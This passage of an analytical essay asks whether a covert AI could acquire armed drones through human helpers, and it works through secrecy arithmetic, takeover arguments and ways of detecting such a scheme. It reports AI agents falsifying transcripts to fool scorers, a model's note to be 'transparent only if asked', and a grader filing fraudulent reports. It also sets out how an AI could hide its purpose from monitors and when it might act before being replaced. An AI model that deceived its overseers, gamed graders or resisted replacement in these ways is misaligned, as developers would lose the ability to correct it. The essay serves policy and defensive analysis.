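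The first reading may describe the future better, because OpenAI says it has since changed its practice. It told Forlini that it now monitors all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations, and blocks models from using the live internet during both. According to the company, when a severe alarm goes off, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning before the Hugging Face attack may be too favourable, because it already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring.

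Better monitoring helps only if the logs are accurate, and some were not. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated to mislead the program that scored them. Forlini reports that models in training left notes for their future selves, including one that read "be transparent only if asked". Because no human team could read everything, AI models do much of the checking. The model that graded the hospital data task marked some of the answers correct and did not consistently object to how the agent had got the data. In the October incident, a grader itself tried to file fraudulent reports.

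A covert AI that expected its developer to read its reasoning would have good reason to leave its purpose out. Hiding its actions would be harder, because a purchase or a message to a courier normally appears in the logs whether or not the AI explains it. Each action might look innocent alone. But unlike the firms that sold to the Islamic State, a developer can see all of the actions if the AI is running on the developer's systems and somebody checks the whole sequence.

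Outsiders would probably be less help in discovering an AI that acts through human intermediaries than they were in 2026. Hugging Face found intruders in its systems, and the agents had left thousands of edits on a wiki that anyone could read. A seller who is paid and ships the goods has no such reason to investigate. If the AI stole the money, the victim might complain, but there would be no such victim if the AI had earned the money or its owner had provided it. Discovery would then depend even more on the developer.

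In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, access to its models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. The reports are not out yet.

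## Which differences change the procurement picture

The verdicts in this table apply to an AI of roughly human ability that wants a few armed drones and has to hide the plan from its developer.

| Difference | Stage it affects | Case that tests it | How much it changes that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design skill | Design, assembly | Novices in a laboratory; programmers with a robot dog | Little for a shop-bought drone; much for designing an aircraft that no shop sells |
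| Many identities | Purchase | North Korean remote workers; the UK test of 2026 | Not at all in a shop that takes cash; little with sellers who want proof; much with those who only want a plausible customer |
| Many purchases at once | Purchase | OpenAI's agents of July 2026 | Little for one drone; possibly much for a stockpile |
| No hands | Delivery, assembly, munitions | RentAHuman and Andon Market | Little for delivery; much for assembly and munitions |
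| Traceable payments | Payment | The Islamic State's buyers; the borrowed crypto wallet | Little before the goods arrive; more if the buyer needs further deliveries |
| Dependence on recruited or deceived people | Delivery to use | The truck drivers in Russia; recruits for sabotage in Europe | Little for transport; much for anything a helper must knowingly do |
| Need for secrecy | Every stage | The late discovery of OpenAI's agents | Much if the developer reads its logs; little if it does not |

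The three advantages mostly help with design and purchase, which armed groups already found easy without AI. The handicaps matter most for assembly and munitions, which armed groups found hard even with members, territory and captured stores. A covert AI would have none of these resources.

The conclusion about secrecy is the least certain of the seven because it depends on how closely developers monitor their systems. OpenAI says it changed its own monitoring practice within a few months.

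### The arithmetic of keeping quiet

Any helper could expose the scheme by reporting it, boasting about it or getting arrested. If each helper has the same chance, p, of exposing it, and nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's, the chance that none of n helpers exposes it is (1 − p)^n.

| People involved | p = 0.2% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 35% |
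| 50 | 90% | 36% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 82% | 13% | Under 0.01% |

These values of p are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people expose an AI that has hired them. The result for fifty people ranges from 90 percent to almost nothing depending on which value is right, so the calculation is more useful for comparing a small scheme with a large one than for predicting how either would end.

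The assumption that helpers act independently is also wrong, and the correlation between them can help or hurt the AI. An AI might tell all its helpers the same cover story. Suppose the story is sound half the time, in which case nobody exposes the scheme, and bad the other half, in which case each helper has a 4 percent chance of exposing it. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance that all fifty keep quiet rises from 36 to 56 percent. However, exposures also become clustered. When the story is bad, there is a 60 percent chance that two or more helpers will expose the scheme, and two matching reports are much harder for the police to dismiss than one.

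The formula also gives the chance of exposure but leaves out how much an exposure would reveal. Suppose the fifty people work in ten groups of five that share nothing. Each group has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, so on average nine survive, and at least one almost certainly will. But if all ten groups send parcels to one consignee or take money from one account, a single report can lead investigators to everybody. The phone shop near the Syrian border and the house in Arizona were such shared points.

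Working through separate groups would help an AI that needed only one of them to succeed. It would help much less with an armed drone, because the aircraft, the munitions and a person able to put them together have to be in the same place. The groups would also all deal with the same AI, so its logs could connect them.

### What exposed secrets can teach

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could not have stayed secret for long.

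In his model, N people know the secret, each has a probability p of leaking it in any one year, and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes assumed that each of the three secrets had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave him values of p between about 4 in a million and 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. Using the lowest value, he calculated that the risk of exposure stays below 5 percent only if no more than about 2,500 people share a secret for five years, 1,257 for ten years or 125 for a century.

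Grimes's estimates imply a low risk of exposure, between 0.02 and 1.2 percent for fifty people over one year. The illustrative figure of 2 percent per person, which covers a whole scheme rather than a year, implies a 64 percent risk. But Grimes counted only leaks from inside, not discovery by outsiders, which is how most hired arsonists would expect to be caught. The people keeping secrets in his cases were also mostly salaried officials, while a stranger doing an illegal errand for a few hundred euros has no career to protect and may already have a police record.

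He also deliberately overcounted the people who knew. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 of them knew, the same calculation would give a p about a hundred times higher.

The formula breaks down for very large groups, though this matters little for a covert AI. The term in square brackets can never exceed 1, so the model allows an average of at most one exposure per unit of time, however many people know. In 2016 the unit was a year, and a cancer cure hidden by 714,000 people would take 3.17 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used weeks instead. A secret kept by about 887,000 drug company employees would reach the same chance of exposure in 45 weeks, although the risk per person was practically the same. Measured in years, it would take just over three.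 For fifty people, the choice of unit makes almost no difference. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a separate error five weeks after the original paper was published, but that error affects only groups whose size changes.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, the most thorough critic of Grimes's model, objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail* (2022) that we cannot infer from three exposed secrets how many remain hidden. He also argues that a large operation may have only a few people who understand it, while the rest do ordinary work. Grimes accepts that only people who know about the deception count, but thinks nearly everyone in the field would have to know about a scientific fraud. That defence does not apply to a covert AI, because its couriers and warehouse staff would have no reason to check anyone's data.

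Hagen's other main point is that leaks often expose nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the telephone company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. A man who tells the police that a computer program hired him to collect a crate may have even more trouble being taken seriously. But the police would probably want to know what was in the crate even if they didn't believe him about the program.

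Hagen overreaches when he claims a simple proof that Grimes's analysis is invalid. He argues that large secrets can last because the Tuskegee study went on for forty years and Grimes puts the number of people involved at 6,700. But Grimes's own formula, with his lowest value of p, gives a secret of that size a 34 percent chance of surviving for forty years. The case is therefore compatible with Grimes's equation, though it contradicts his statement that secrets shared by a thousand people quickly become untenable.

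Hagen also quotes another philosopher, M Dentith, who points out that each of the three whistleblowers worked for the institution involved and found out about the wrongdoing without having taken part in it. For a covert AI, the equivalent would be an employee of the developer who reads the logs, so counting only the AI's helpers leaves out some of the people most likely to expose it. Such an employee would also have to get somebody to act. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and what one OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 did not reach the people handling the July outage.

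### Whether a body matters

The discussion so far treats human helpers as the main obstacle, but many people who worry about AI think the lack of a body is a weak constraint. Holden Karnofsky gives their best short argument on Cold Takes. He imagines a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should be worried. They could recruit allies, for instance by promising to treat them well after winning. Those allies could rent property and servers, and the authorities might struggle to spot the danger because everything would officially belong to humans.

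The argument depends heavily on the size of that population. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. A population that large could lose most of its helpers and carry on. But a covert AI could not run that many copies on its developer's machines unnoticed, because the machines would be doing no other work. Even the roughly 1,200 agents of July 2026 overloaded one of OpenAI's services.

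Karnofsky also describes a much smaller case, in which one AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits a few people and starts making money. From outside, this might look like a small firm renting computers to trade on financial markets. This case is harder for sceptics to answer, but the AI mainly buys computing time, which, as Karnofsky notes, a customer can rent without appearing in person. Nobody has to carry it across a border or store it. The example is a good argument that software could acquire money and computers, but a much weaker one that it could acquire weapons.

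A companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and that it could take over robots by hacking them or manipulating people. If two helpers were enough, the chance of one talking would offer little protection, since if each had a 2 percent chance of talking, both would keep quiet 96 percent of the time. But the claim that so few would be enough rests on a guess about what a far more intelligent AI could get two people to do. The couple who prepared Ukraine's attack from inside Russia still needed a state behind them. A review in Lawfare says that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled, and perhaps cannot settle, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

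The best argument that physical dependence strongly constrains AI systems is that they need people to maintain their electricity supply, cables and computers. A reader's comment on Understanding AI quotes the observation that few if any robots are dexterous enough to mend overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that badly damaged human society would risk cutting off its own supplies. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could get rid of people soon, but it casts little doubt on whether an AI could obtain a few drones, because engineers would still come to work after a single attack.

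The dependence may not last. The same reader expects robots to manage such jobs soon, and suggests that governments consider banning robots that can. Rodriguez's guest thinks superintelligent systems could build a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories, much as countries converted civilian industry to military production in wartime. Even if that forecast is right, nobody could convert a car factory in secret. The robots would exist because their owners wanted them, and a covert AI would still have to gain control of them without the owners noticing.

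The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks, and running a power grid without people is far harder than getting a parcel collected. For a drone plot, the cases suggest that lacking a body would do little to stop an AI from getting errands done, but would make it much harder to get skilled, dangerous work from someone who knows what it is for. Better robots would reduce that difficulty, and more persuasive AI might too, though the experiments with charity donations are a poor guide to whether persuasion would help.

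### An AI that chose another route

The drone analogy may still pick the wrong kind of actor, even if all of this is true. An AI could work through an organisation that already has people and weapons, or wait until it no longer needed them, instead of starting from nothing like a new armed group.

An existing armed group could supply fighters, smugglers, munitions and somewhere to practise, and the AI could offer money and technical advice. But the group would choose the targets and the timing, and its leaders would probably want to know who was helping them. The jihadist groups in Nigeria learned from foreign fighters they could meet. AI companies' filters are also supposed to catch long technical conversations with militants.

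A lawful company could take in deliveries, as Andon Market did for Luna. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might also falsify what a company sees, appearing to work hard for it while doing something else. This would solve the delivery problem, but a shop cannot order munitions. An arms manufacturer could order them, but it has licences to protect and knows its goods are dangerous.

Working through a government would remove the procurement problem, because a government already has an arsenal. Karnofsky mentions a possible deal in which a government helps AI systems defend territory. An AI adviser might also recommend weapons purchases that suited its own aims without disclosing them. The objection is strongest here, because neither route would alert a bank or a parcel depot, and we could learn almost nothing from the history of insurgents buying quadcopters. An open deal would be risky for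 the AI, though, because the officials would then know that it had aims of its own and could tell its developer.

Waiting might be safer for an AI system than acting alone. Karnofsky compares patient AI systems to a population that avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government until it sees a chance to rise up together. Christiano expects that AI systems will eventually do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and even ordinary law enforcement. As long as most of them behaved, they would stop or report one that did not, but if they all misbehaved at once, there might be nobody left to stop them. Christiano calls his conclusions speculative and puts the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than very likely.

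Suppose an AI is deciding whether to act now or carry on quietly. Let S be the value it places on success, F the value of failure, and B the value of carrying on quietly. If an attempt has probability q of success, it is worthwhile only if qS + (1 − q)F is greater than B, so q has to exceed (B − F)/(S − F). If success is worth 100 to the AI, carrying on quietly is worth 60 and failure is worth 0, it should act only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. A plan with fifty helpers who each have a 2 percent chance of exposing it fails that test on secrecy alone. A plan with ten such helpers might pass if the AI was confident about everything else.

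The numbers are invented, but they help explain why a weak AI would be easier to deter than a very powerful one. An AI that was almost certain to succeed could ignore the consequences of failure. It could also look for a plan that avoided whatever it was unwilling to do. If an AI has only one workable plan, and that plan requires lying to couriers, even a crude aversion to lying might stop it. An AI that cares only about finishing this week's task would also have no use for a plot that takes a year.

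Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers often retrain and replace their models, and a successor may not share the old model's aims. If the prospect of replacement reduced the value of quiet work from 60 to 20, the AI in the example would act on a 20 percent chance, and the plan with fifty helpers could become worth trying. The wrong-actor objection is therefore strong for an AI that can wait. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is more likely to resemble the Islamic State's buyers in having a deadline, a limited budget and a need for someone to collect a parcel.

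### Where such an effort would be visible

AI developers are best placed to detect a covert AI running on their own systems, because their logs cover its purchases, payments and messages before anything is delivered. Monitors built from a different model would be sensible, since copies of one model can share blind spots, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

How a developer responds to catching an AI misbehaving also matters. Christiano warns that penalising a model for bad behaviour may teach it either to behave well or only to avoid bad behaviour that people notice. It could even learn that small misdeeds fail and that only a very large one is worth attempting. He therefore hopes that developers who find a serious case will resist using it as just another training example. They could instead treat it as evidence that something is wrong with the model.

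If the AI had left its developer's computers, companies that rent out computing power would become more important. A drone plot might need only a few parcels, but the AI would have to keep running somewhere, and renting machines would mean paying every month. These payments would give investigators a longer trail than a single delivery, though they might look like those of any small technology firm.

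Sellers are in a much worse position. Suppose one order in a million belongs to a covert scheme, and a seller's screening catches nine out of ten such orders but also flags one honest order in a hundred. Out of a million orders, it would flag about 10,000, of which probably at most one would belong to a scheme. No shop can investigate 10,000 customers to find one. If a carrier then applied an independent check with the same error rates, only about 100 flagged orders would remain. Real checks are not fully independent, because an honest small trader near a border might fail both. These rates are illustrative too, but combining weak signals from different firms would probably help more than asking each seller to be stricter.

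Carriers can see when goods ordered under many names are going to one address, which sellers cannot. Payment firms can see one account paying for several apparently unrelated customers. Both kinds of records will often come too late to stop the first delivery, but they can lead from one known helper to the others. Pooling such information also puts innocent people at risk, as the probable case of mistaken identity in Şanlıurfa shows.

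Sellers are more likely to catch an illicit order for munitions or other tightly controlled goods. These goods have few lawful buyers, so false alarms are rarer and sellers have time to ask questions about each order. An AI could not avoid the need to buy them by designing a better aircraft or inventing more customers, so this stage is a good place to concentrate effort.

Hiring platforms can see which tasks come from the same client, while workers see only their own tasks. A platform could tell workers which clients are software, require a named person to answer for each program, and give workers a way to report jobs that turn out to differ from their descriptions.

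Making it easier for helpers to report could directly lower the chance that a scheme stays secret. The long detention of the Spiderweb drivers may discourage innocent helpers from going to the police, and guilty ones like the Leyton arsonists cannot report without confessing. If prosecutors treated prompt reports more leniently, and helpers knew it, the chance that any one helper reports (p) might rise. With ten helpers, an increase in p from 2 to 5 percent would cut the chance that they all keep quiet from 82 to 60 percent. With only two helpers, that chance would fall from 96 to 90 percent, so the developer would probably have to catch a very small scheme.
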